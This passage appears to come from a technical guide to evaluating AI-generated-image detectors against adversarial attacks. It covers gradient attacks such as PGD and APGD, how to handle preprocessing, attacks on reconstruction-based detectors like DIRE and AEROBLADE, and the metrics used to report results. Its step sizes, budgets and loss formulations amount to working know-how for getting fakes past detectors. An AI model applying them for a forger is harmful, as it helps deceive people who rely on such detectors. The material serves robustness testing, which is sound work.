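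JPEG compression also blocks gradients because it rounds numbers. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) attacks 12 detectors together and puts a differentiable simulation of JPEG at quality 80 before each detector pass. The gradients then reflect the compressed image that the detectors will receive.

#### Resizing and cropping

When a detector shrinks an image, each value in the small version is a weighted average of several original values. Backpropagation distributes the gradient among those original values, so the tester can apply the perturbation budget to the full-size image. Running PGD on the small version would test a different attack, since the attacker submits the full-size image. Enlarging the attacked small version and letting the detector shrink it again would also alter the perturbation.

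Preprocessing that is part of building the test set can be done before the attack loop. Eddoubi and colleagues cropped every image to 256 by 256 pixels before attacking it, and released the cropped images. They cropped the images rather than shrinking them because shrinking would have smoothed away some of the fine traces that detectors use.

Four of the RAID detectors (UnivFD, RINE and the two versions of DRCT) then crop to the central 224 by 224 pixels, so their gradients are zero everywhere in the outer border. Each PGD step uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero there, so an attack on one of these detectors alone never changes the border if it starts from the unmodified image. A random start leaves noise in the border, which degrades the image without changing the score. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors together, only the three that process the whole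 image had nonzero gradients in the border.

A crop like this would limit the attack on the linear detector from the earlier example. If the detector reads only the central 150,528 values and its weights have the same average size as before, the attack can shift the logit by about 4.7. This lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15, compared with 0.04 without the crop.

#### Normalisation

Networks usually take normalised input. For each colour channel, the code subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. Under the common ImageNet convention, the standard deviation for the red channel is 0.229. Red values from 0 to 1 become values from about −2.1 to 2.2, and a change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.137.

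If a tester applies a budget of 0.031 to the normalised values instead, the picture can change by only 0.031 × 0.229, or about 1.8 grey levels. The tester would report a budget of 8/255, but the attack would have less than a quarter of that. On the linear detector that reads the whole image, shrinking the budget by this factor would lower the score from 0.95 only to 0.83. The detector would still classify the image as AI-generated, and it would look robust because of a coding error. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 is a separate mistake that damages the image itself.

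The easiest fix is to make normalisation the first layer of the network. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values, so ε, α and the clipping range need no conversion. The alternative is to convert each limit to the normalised scale. *GraphRectify* (2026), which attacks networks that detect adversarial images, adjusts the perturbations and their bounds to each dataset's normalisation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, defines its budget on raw pixels and converts it when a model takes standardised input. The step size needs the same conversion as the budget.

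### Variants of the attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is projected gradient descent with a single iteration and a step size equal to the budget. *GraphRectify*, for instance, uses one step of 8/255 with no random start.

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) repeats FGSM with smaller steps. Mądry and colleagues describe this multi-step version as essentially PGD, but papers often list the two separately and use "PGD" for the version with a random start.

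The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

v ← μv + g / ‖g‖₁

δ ← δ + α · sign(v)

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, and dividing by it gives each iteration's gradient the same overall size. μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. At μ = 1 they don't fade, so one unusual gradient is less likely to reverse the attack's direction.

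Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, compared PGD with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on detectors. Each attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, and they used only images that the detector had classified correctly. Four of the tests were white-box, on Wang's design and on a detector built from the small network MobileNet, each trained on two datasets. PGD made the detectors misclassify an average of 93.1% of the images, compared with 66.2% for both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

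That gap is surprising, because Diao and colleagues give the same update formula for I-FGSM and PGD. If the random start was the only difference, the gradient at the unaltered image was probably a poor guide to evading the detector for many images. A tester who ran only I-FGSM would have overestimated the detectors' robustness.

Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein, chooses its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checks come after iterations 22, 41 and 57, and later ones follow more closely. At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

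- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image found so far. It also mixes each new move with a quarter of the previous one, as momentum. It returns the best image from the whole run, whereas the basic loop returns the last one even if an earlier image had a higher loss.

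Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 object classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 classifiers. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), which attacks detectors that compare an image with a reconstruction of it, uses a 100-step adaptive PGD to avoid bias from choosing the step size by hand.

APGD helped much less in RAID. Eddoubi and colleagues ran it for ten iterations on groups of detectors, then tested the images on a detector outside the group. It reduced AUROC by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points more than PGD did. APGD has little time to adapt its step size in ten iterations, since the first check comes after the third. The result also doesn't show how APGD compares with PGD when the attacker has the detector's own gradients.

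### Settings in published tests

Two ratios make attack settings easier to compare. The first is the step-to-budget ratio, α/ε. The second, shown in the last column of the table below, is the reach divided by the budget, Kα/ε. The reach, Kα, is the farthest a pixel value could move from its start in K steps without projection or clipping.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) sets the step size to 2ε/K, and *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* sets it to ε/K. The other papers in the table use fixed numbers.

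| Work | Budget ε | Step size α | Iterations K | α/ε | Reach/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Diao and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mavali and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
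| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 32/255 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Demchenko and colleagues | 1/255 to 10/255 | 2ε/K | 20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| *Adversarial Deepfake Generation*, with momentum | 2/255 | 0.5/255 | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | several | ε/K | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Setting the step size to a quarter of the budget is close to a convention. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) calls it standard practice, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD behaves from step to step, describes it as consistent with common protocols. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 and kept it for their hardest test because other settings didn't lower accuracy significantly. They checked this on an object classifier trained to resist PGD, so the result is weak evidence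 that the setting suits an ordinary image detector.

Mavali and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 20 iterations on detectors and found that the AUROC differed by less than one percentage point. This supports stopping at ten iterations, but the step size could still be wrong, and the best step size may differ between detectors.

The formulas fix the reach by tying the step size to the number of iterations. With ε/K, a value that starts at the original can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. A single reversal, like the one in the pixel example, leaves it short. With 2ε/K, the reach is twice the budget, just enough to cross from one edge of the permitted range to the other. A value may need to move that far after a random start, which Demchenko and colleagues use. Another common rule, 2.5ε/K, leaves some room for reversals. For ten iterations at 8/255, it gives the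 familiar step of 2/255.

A report that gives only "PGD, 20 iterations, 8/255" omits the step size, which would be 0.8/255 under the 2ε/K rule but 2/255 under the quarter-of-the-budget convention. To repeat the attack, another tester also needs to know the starting point, the loss, which classes of image the attack altered and which preprocessing steps the gradient calculation included.

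## Attacking detectors that compare an image with its reconstruction

Detectors such as AEROBLADE and DIRE treat a small reconstruction error as a sign of a fake. PGD works against them too, but the gradient has to run through the generative model, which can take a lot of memory. The attacker can also target the reconstruction error directly, without a classifier.

### How reconstruction gives a fake away

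A latent diffusion model first makes a picture in compressed form, and a decoder D then turns it into pixels. The matching encoder E compresses an existing picture. AEROBLADE runs an image through both and computes

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where d is a version of LPIPS. Ricker and colleagues explain that the decoder can produce only a limited range of images. A generated image is already in that range, while a photograph gets moved to the nearest image that is. AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error, since nobody knows in advance which generator made a picture. With three autoencoders, its average precision was between 0.978 and 0.999 on images from seven generators.

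DIRE runs a diffusion model backwards to turn the image into noise, then forwards to rebuild it. *LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) skips the full reconstruction. It adds known noise to a compressed version of the image, has the diffusion model predict that noise in one step, and uses the prediction error. It is about eight times faster than DIRE.

| Detector | What it measures | What gives the verdict | Main difficulty for PGD |
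|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | Change after encoding and decoding | A threshold | Several autoencoders |
| DIRE | Change after 20 diffusion steps each way | A classifier that sees only the error | Memory |
| LaRE² | Error in predicting added noise, averaged over four draws | A classifier that sees the error and the image | Randomness |

Before attacking DIRE, a tester should also check that the classifier doesn't rely on file format. Ricker and colleagues found that DIRE's released data stored the error images of photographs as JPEGs and those of generated pictures as lossless PNGs. When they converted the PNGs to JPEG, the released classifiers' accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. These classifiers label almost every uncompressed error image as fake. An attack computes the error image in memory, with no JPEG step, so they could misclassify a photograph before the attack changes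 any pixels. A tester could mistake that error for a successful attack.

### How PGD reverses the comparison

An imaginary autoencoder replaces both values in a two-pixel image with their average. It reproduces a generated image with values (100, 100) perfectly, but it turns a photograph with values (90, 110) into (100, 100), an error of 10 grey levels per pixel.

An attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels can change the generated image to (108, 92), which raises its error to 8, and the photograph to (98, 102), which lowers its error to 2. The photograph now has a lower error than the generated image, so the detector gets both wrong.

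In a real detector, the gradient shows which changes the autoencoder will fail to copy. The image enters the error formula twice, directly and through the autoencoder, so backpropagation has to follow both paths. Because a large error means "real", the attacker must set the sign of each gradient step to raise the error of generated images and lower that of photographs.

If a detector uses the smallest reconstruction error from several autoencoders, an attacker must push every error above the threshold to pass off a fake as real, but needs to lower only one below it to make a photograph look fake. The gradient of the smallest error runs through only one autoencoder at a time, so an attack on a fake may raise one error only for another to become the smallest. Raising the sum of the errors instead avoids this problem.

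### Memory and randomness

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five denoising steps of a 2 GB diffusion model can take up to 25 GB of memory. DIRE's 40 steps would need around 200 GB at that rate.

Most of the work on this problem comes from research on purification, a defence for ordinary classifiers that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced one such defence, DiffPure, and tested it with the adjoint method. The adjoint method treats the diffusion steps as a differential equation and solves a second equation to get the gradient, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice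 its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Inaccurate gradients can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked DiffPure at 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method, but only 46.8% when it backpropagated directly through a shortened version of the purification process.

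Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the approximation with gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image between steps and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives exact gradients. Their attack cut the accuracy of a DiffPure-style defence to 42.75%, compared with the 70.64% originally reported with the adjoint method.

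*Fragile Reconstruction* uses the adjoint method to attack detectors. Any inaccuracy in the method's gradients would normally weaken an attack, so a successful attack is still evidence that the detector is vulnerable. But if an adjoint attack on DIRE fails, the tester should repeat it with checkpointing before calling the detector robust.

LaRE² draws new noise each time it scores an image, so a gradient from one draw may point in a direction that doesn't help with the next. Lee and Kim recommend averaging the gradient over several draws, and used 20 in their own tests. Measuring the attack's success also requires repeated draws. When Du and colleagues rechecked an earlier attack on a purification defense, the defended classifier's accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per image but 61.57% with 50, so a single draw had made the attack look stronger than it was.

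### Three detectors at 8/255

*Fragile Reconstruction* tests DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on four test sets, each with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. The generators were ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX. They differ considerably in how they work; for example, ADM works directly on pixels, while Stable Diffusion works on compressed images. The detectors were trained on a separate set of 80,000 images per generator.

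Adaptive PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations reduced accuracy to nearly 0% for all three detectors on all four test sets. A detector that labels every image "real" still gets 50% on a balanced set, so a result near zero means the attack made the detectors misclassify photographs as well as fakes.

Varying the budget and the number of iterations brought out differences between the detectors:

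- DIRE collapsed as soon as the attack began.
- LaRE² held out for a while on ADM and FLUX images at small budgets, but its accuracy approached zero on every test set as the attack continued.
- AEROBLADE declined more steadily and kept about 20% accuracy at 1/255 even after 100 iterations.

LaRE² is the main practical concern because a tester who ran only a few iterations at a small budget could have mistaken its slow decline for robustness.

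Random noise lowered accuracy far less than the attack did. At the same maximum budget of 8/255, Gaussian noise left DIRE with about 85% accuracy on the FLUX test set and LaRE² with about 75%. The attack's success therefore depends on the direction of the changes, as it does with ordinary classifiers.

### Attacking the error itself

Demchenko and colleagues studied detectors that have no trained classifier, only a reconstruction error. They developed two attacks that need neither a threshold nor the detector's code. The latent attack pushes the compressed version of the altered image as far as possible from that of the original:

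maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂

The pixel attack increases the reconstruction error directly:

maximise LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ)))

The latent attack needs only the encoder, but it has to start at a random point, as Demchenko and colleagues' attack did. At the unaltered image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient gives no useful direction.

The attacks targeted AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy from the image's own, so plain backgrounds count for less. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. The test set had 100 photographs and 300 generated images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the attacks altered only the generated ones.

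The AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. AEROBLADE was the least robust and RDD the most. With so few images, small differences between detectors are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall to chance level.

The pixel attack was much more effective than the latent one. Against HFI with the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder, the latent attack stopped improving at a budget of 4/255, with an AUROC of about 0.4, and became slightly less effective at larger budgets. This can happen because the latent attack doesn't maximise the quantity that the detector measures. The pixel attack has a similar weakness if it uses the wrong distance. When Demchenko and colleagues replaced LPIPS with mean squared error, the pixel attack became considerably weaker, and HFI and RDD largely withstood it when the detectors used only the Stable Diffusion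 2 autoencoder.

The pixel attack is stronger but also does more visible damage. At 3/255 on Midjourney images, the mean LPIPS between original and altered images was about 0.24 for the latent attack and 0.38 for the pixel attack. SSIM stayed around 0.96 for both, so the damage looks quite different depending on the measure. Demchenko and colleagues call the latent attack "reasonably imperceptible" and concede that the pixel attack is more apparent.

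### Attacks made on other detectors

An attacker may not need a generative model. Diao and colleagues computed attacks on an ordinary classifier of Wang's design, then tested the resulting images on AEROBLADE and DIRE. They used images from Stable Diffusion and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their own attack combines ordinary gradients with gradients computed after random changes to the image's frequencies.

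| Attack computed on Wang's design | AEROBLADE, average precision | DIRE, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| Diao and colleagues' attack | 43.1 | 40.8 |

On a balanced test set, random guessing gives an average precision of about 50, and a completely inverted ranking gives about 31. Both detectors therefore ended up somewhat worse than chance, and plain PGD was nearly as effective as the specialised attack. AEROBLADE was already unreliable on these images before the attack, so DIRE's result is more striking, provided that its perfect score on clean images didn't come from differences in file format. Some of AEROBLADE's drop may also be an effect of noise in general, because autoencoders struggle to reproduce fine detail.

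*Fragile Reconstruction* includes transfer tests in which the attacked detector and the target differed in both method and training data. Average accuracy after the attacks was between 49% and 52%. The attacks mostly made the target give every image the same label, whereas the white-box attack swapped the two labels.

When *Fragile Reconstruction* fed the detectors pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled all of it real, while the version of DIRE trained on ADM images labelled all of it fake. A detector that responds to an attack as AEROBLADE did lets every forgery through, while one that responds as DIRE did catches every forgery but also rejects every photograph. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so a tester needs to report the results for real and fake images separately. AUROC is also worth reporting, because the detector may still rank the images correctly even when all their scores fall on one side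 of its threshold.

### Is the weakness inherent?

Demchenko and colleagues argue that the method itself is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, at least in detectors without a trained classifier. These detectors all treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an image is real, and an attacker can follow gradients through the autoencoder to raise that error. Keeping the detector secret helps less than usual, because someone who makes a fake with an open-source model already has the matching autoencoder. Demchenko and colleagues expect the attacks to work on future detectors that use the same method.

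Demchenko and colleagues tested autoencoders from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Attacks computed on one generally remained effective when the detector used another, which is decent evidence that an attacker doesn't need the detector's exact autoencoder. This doesn't establish that every autoencoder is vulnerable, and they acknowledge that attacks using proprietary generators may be less effective.

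The full version of RDD may be an exception. It adds a second score, omitted from the main experiments, based on how well a diffusion model can denoise the compressed image. This score became better at spotting fakes as the attack grew stronger. It made the latent attack noticeably less effective but helped much less against the pixel attack. Neither attack targeted the second score, so the full detector still needs to be tested against an attack that targets both scores.

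*Fragile Reconstruction* offers a more general explanation, which is that reconstruction errors are small compared with the changes an attacker can cause in them. It measures the change in the detector's error features relative to their original size:

ρ = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

Here φ(x) stands for the error features. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the change the attack made was nearly as large as the original features. ρ was lower for LaRE².

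This explains well why the tested detectors fail, but it depends on how large the errors are relative to the attack budget. In the two-pixel example, the attack succeeded because the photograph's error of 10 was less than twice the budget. A photograph with values (80, 120) would start with an error of 20, and the attacker could reduce it only to 12, still above the fake's 8. A reconstruction method with a wide enough gap in error between real and generated images could withstand an attack with the same budget, provided that small changes to the image didn't cause large changes in the reconstruction.

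Training the detectors to resist attack gave mixed results. DIRE still had almost no accuracy under attack, but to save computation, its training altered the error features instead of the image's pixels, so the classifier was never trained on the kind of attack it later faced. LaRE² kept 90.3% accuracy on FLUX images at 8/255, and between 23% and 39% on the other three test sets. Its training also left out the gradient through the error features, and a tester should check that the final attack included it. Even if the 90.3% is confirmed, it may not show that reconstruction error is a reliable signal under attack, because LaRE²'s classifier also takes the image as input and could have learned to rely on that.

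## Measuring whether an attack succeeded

Researchers report an attack's success as the fall in the detector's accuracy, the fall in its AUROC, or the percentage of images that fooled it. These figures can differ widely for the same attack. When Mavali and colleagues attacked the commercial detector HIVE at 8/255, its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766. But at a threshold where HIVE wrongly flagged 5% of real images, the share of AI-generated images it caught fell from 99% to 30%.

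### Five measures

Robust accuracy is the detector's accuracy on attacked images:

robust accuracy = images classified correctly after the attack / all images

Accuracy under attack shows how often the detector still classifies images correctly. The errors counted include images that the detector would have misclassified without the attack, so the figure means little without the detector's accuracy on clean images.

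The per-image success rate leaves those images out:

per-image success rate = images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it / images classified correctly before the attack

The attack success rate is the share of the detector's correct verdicts that the attack overturns. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, uses the same formula but calls the result the "fooling rate" and averages it across classes. If a tester attacks every image and the attack corrects none of the detector's mistakes, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

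AUROC needs no threshold. It compares every AI-generated image with every real one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the AI-generated image scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

The attacked AUROC is the same calculation after the attack, and shows whether the detector still ranks fakes above real images. The relative AUROC drop gives the loss as a share of the starting value:

relative AUROC drop = (clean AUROC − attacked AUROC) / clean AUROC

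For the true-positive rate at 5% false positives, the tester finds the threshold τ₅ at which the detector wrongly flags 5% of real images, and then calculates

true-positive rate = AI-generated images that score at least τ₅ / all AI-generated images

The true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate is the share of fakes a detector catches when it wrongly flags one in 20 real images. Readers should check which class a paper treats as positive. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) treats real images as the positives, so its "false positives" are fakes that the detector classified as real.

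### One attack, very different numbers

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives four real images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four fakes scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It misclassifies one real image and one fake. The fake scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.94.

An attacker now alters only the fakes, and their scores fall to 0.05, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The detector now misses all three fakes it had caught. But the fake still scores higher in eight of the 16 fake-real pairs, because some real images also have very low scores. The AUROC is 0.5, a relative drop of 47%.

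If the attacker also alters the real images, raising their scores to 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, every real image scores above every fake. The AUROC is then 0 and the relative drop is 100%.

| Measure | No attack | Fakes attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Per-image success rate | – | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (6 of 6) |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relative AUROC drop | – | 47% | 100% |
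| Fakes caught with no more than 5% false positives | 75% | 0% | 0% |

(With only four real images, the last row has to allow no false positives at all.)

The fakes have the same scores in both attacks, so the relative drop more than doubles only because the attacker also altered the real images. A strong enough attack on fakes alone can still push the AUROC almost to zero, which is how Carlini and Farid reached 0.0005.

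AUROC is a poor measure for attacks that stop as soon as the verdict flips. Carlini and Farid's first attack looked for the smallest change that would take a fake's score below the threshold. If such an attack left the three detected fakes in the example at 0.49, all three would escape detection, but the AUROC would be 0.75, a relative drop of only 20%. For attacks with no fixed budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead of a success rate.

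### The dispute over "attack success rate"

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates (ASRs) that aren't comparable. Their main example is attempts to get language models to break their rules, but the same problem occurs in papers on image detectors, where ASR has several meanings.

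Eddoubi and colleagues use "ASR" for the relative AUROC drop. In the example above, they would report an ASR of 47% for an attack that got every fake past the detector. Their ASR can also be negative, which is impossible for a share of images. When they attacked LaDeDa at 32/255 and ran the CLIP version of DRCT on the resulting images, DRCT's AUROC rose slightly, giving an ASR of −4.5%. They had a good reason to avoid thresholds, since nobody had calibrated the detectors' thresholds for their images, but "relative AUROC drop" would have been a clearer name.

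Diao and colleagues call the per-image success rate ASR and attack only images that the detector classified correctly. Carlini and colleagues point out that other papers count any change of classification as a success, even if the original classification was wrong. With only two labels, an attack can then "succeed" by correcting the detector, as when the detector classifies a fake as a real photograph but labels the altered version "AI-generated".

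*FARE* (2026), which presents a method for checking whether an image comes from a certified generator, adds a condition on appearance. An attack succeeds only if it changes the verdict and keeps the LPIPS distance from the original below 0.05. With PGD at a budget of 0.025, or about 6/255, the success rate on one test set depended almost entirely on this condition:

| LPIPS limit | Success rate |
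|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 5.53% |
| 0.25 | 23.86% |
| 0.5 | 58.10% |
| None | 77.64% |

A developer can reasonably include an LPIPS limit in a robustness claim. But if a tester runs ordinary PGD and then discards the images that exceed the limit, the result probably understates the risk, because an attacker who knew about the limit would add it to the loss. A limit of 0.05 is also strict, given that RAID's images at 8/255 have a mean LPIPS of 0.09.

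Mavali and colleagues reject ASR, arguing that it can't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was weak to begin with. They instead report an "AUROC Drop Ratio", which has the same formula as the ASR in RAID.

If a tester counts every missed fake as a successful attack, the success rate includes fakes the detector would have missed anyway. In a hypothetical test, two detectors each see 100 fakes. Before the attack, the first catches all 100 and the second catches 40. The attack makes each detector miss 30 fakes it had caught, so the first now misses 30 and the second misses 90. The tester would report success rates of 30% and 90%, although the attack changed the same number of verdicts on each detector.

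Diao and colleagues attack only correctly classified images. Doing the same here removes the 60 fakes that the second detector had already missed and changes the rates to 30% and 75%. The two rates are still measured on different sets of images. The 40 fakes that the second detector caught may have scored barely above its threshold, which would make them easy to push below it.

The relative AUROC drop has a similar weakness, because chance is 0.5 for every detector. A detector that falls from 0.99 to 0.5 has a relative drop of 49%. The same relative drop takes another detector from 0.73 to 0.37, where it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Dividing by the clean AUROC therefore doesn't make the two detectors fully comparable, and readers also need the clean and attacked values, which Mavali and colleagues give in their tables.

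Their objection is a good reason to report the detector's performance on unattacked images next to any success rate, but a weaker reason to leave out per-image results. Anyone who runs a detector at a fixed threshold needs to know how many fakes will get past it.

### Combining several attacks

If a tester runs more than one attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image instead of choosing the attack with the best average. Write c(a, x) = 1 if the detector still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if not. Then

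robust accuracy = average over images of the minimum over attacks of c(a, x)

Suppose two attacks each fool the detector on a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an attacker who could try both would fool the detector every time. Counting an image as correct only if the detector classifies it correctly under both attacks therefore gives an accuracy of 0%. The equivalent for AUROC uses each fake image's lowest score across the attacks and each real image's highest.

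### What an average hides

Diao and colleagues computed their attack on Wang's design and tested the altered images on several other detectors, including LGrad, which passes an image through another network and classifies the resulting gradients. The attack's overall success rate on LGrad was 50.2%, an average of two very different rates.

| Detector | Real and fake together | Real images | AI-generated images |
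|---|---|---|---|
| LGrad | 50.2% | 14.6% | 85.8% |
| FreqNet | 47.1% | 5.8% | 88.4% |
| GramNet | 87.8% | 76.4% | 99.2% |
| UnivFD | 16.6% | 31.5% | 1.7% |

A forger using this attack would get about six out of seven detected fakes past LGrad. Against UnivFD, the attack would be nearly useless to a forger, but it would make the detector label as AI-generated almost a third of the photographs it had classified correctly. That rate would matter much more than the 16.6% to someone trying to discredit real pictures.

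Diao and colleagues suspect that detectors such as LGrad and FreqNet rely on a narrow set of patterns in fakes, so a small disturbance is enough to hide those patterns. They don't explain why the result is reversed for UnivFD.

*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* found a more extreme split between real and AI-generated images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, its detector labelled every AI-generated image as real but still classified 6,492 real images correctly. Those real images would keep its overall accuracy above zero even though it could no longer detect any AI-generated images.

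Averages over generators can also be misleading, because they can hide a case where an attack worked less well. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of detector and image generator and measured recall, the share of fakes that a detector still caught at a threshold of 0.5. With full access to the detectors, an attack called MIG cut average recall to 1.56%. It worked almost perfectly on most combinations, but the GramNet detector still caught 17.6% of the fakes from a generator called VAR, which accounts for more than half of the remaining recall.

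Awad and colleagues also report each detector's recall before the attack, which is good practice. But their figures cover only fakes, so readers can't tell whether a detector catches fakes by labelling nearly every image AI-generated.

### Detectors that were already failing

Diao and colleagues also trained detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on fakes from other generators. Before any attack, one detector, built on an image-classification network called Swin, was 50.8% accurate on a balanced mix of real images and fakes from ADM. It classified all the real images correctly but caught only 1.5% of the fakes.

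Wang's design did no better, catching 1.2% of the ADM fakes. Diao and colleagues then computed attacks on the Swin detector and tested the altered images on Wang's design:

| Source of the fakes | Fakes caught before the attack | Success rate, all images | Success rate, real images | Success rate, fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.6% | 44.2% | 3.4% | 85.1% |
| ADM | 1.2% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% |

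The attack made the detector miss every ADM fake it had originally detected, yet the overall rate makes the detector look about nine times as robust on ADM images. This is because Diao and colleagues attacked only images that the detector had classified correctly. In the ADM test, nearly all of these were real photographs, which the attack rarely affected.

The 100% success rate is also weak evidence because it would be based on only about 12 images, the number the detector would have caught out of 1,000 ADM fakes. Diao and colleagues call robustness tests on such data futile and recommend test sets on which the detector has high accuracy. A report should still mention the detector's failure on unattacked images, because a forger who uses ADM doesn't need an attack.

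A detector's low score on attacked images can also make an attack look stronger than it was. In a small test with RAID images, HIVE missed 56% of the attacked fakes, but it had already missed 40% of the same fakes before the attack.

Averaging over datasets can hide this problem. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, the Corvi detector had an average clean AUROC of 0.854, but it scored 1.00 on one dataset and 0.63 on another.

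### Choosing the threshold before the attack

A tester should choose the threshold on a separate set of clean images and keep it fixed during the attack. In the example with eight images, altering only the fakes cut accuracy to 37.5% at the original threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.33 after seeing the attacked scores would raise accuracy to 62.5%, but an operator couldn't do that without knowing in advance how the attack would shift the scores.

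AUROC covers every possible threshold, so it can stay high even when many fakes pass at the threshold the operator uses. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested a CLIP-based detector with noise of up to 16/255 in a strip covering 22% of each fake's height. In one comparison, the AUROC fell only 6%, from 0.997 to 0.938, while the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 1% to 35.6%. Many of those fakes scored below the threshold but still higher than most real images.

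Two detectors with nearly the same clean AUROC can catch different shares of fakes at the same false-positive rate. Mavali and colleagues measured an average clean AUROC of 0.854 for Corvi and 0.856 for the ConvNeXt version of DRCT. At a 5% false-positive rate, Corvi caught 60.1% of fakes and DRCT caught 51.6%.

Carlini and Farid also used a 5% false-positive rate, but they considered it high because fakes are a small share of the images online. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded pictures are fake and a detector catches 95 of them. At a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 495 real pictures, so only 16% of the pictures it flags are fake. At a 1% rate, which *FARE* uses in some of its tests, it would flag 99 real pictures, and about half of the flagged pictures would be fake if it still caught 95 fakes. The right rate depends on how common fakes are and on what happens to a flagged picture.

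Testers should also report whether they set this threshold using clean or attacked real images. In the example with eight images, a threshold just above 0.6 produces no false positives on the four clean real images, but three after the attacker alters them. It's best to keep the threshold set on clean images and report the false-positive rate under attack separately. Otherwise the tester is again adjusting the detector to an attack that the operator can't anticipate.

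Some detectors come without a threshold. Demchenko and colleagues therefore report only AUROC, adding that the scores of the reconstruction-based detectors they tested vary between datasets. AUROC is reasonable for comparing methods, but anyone who uses such a detector to make decisions has to pick a threshold, and claiming that the detector is robust in that use requires results at that threshold.

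A detector that can reject an image, declining to classify it, needs a second threshold for how uncertain it must be to do so. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how accuracy on unattacked images changes with this threshold. The tester should also count rejected images separately, because rejecting an attacked fake stops the forgery only if the operator withholds the image or has someone check it.

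### Sample size and confidence intervals

A success rate from a small test can be far from the true value. For a rate p measured on n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

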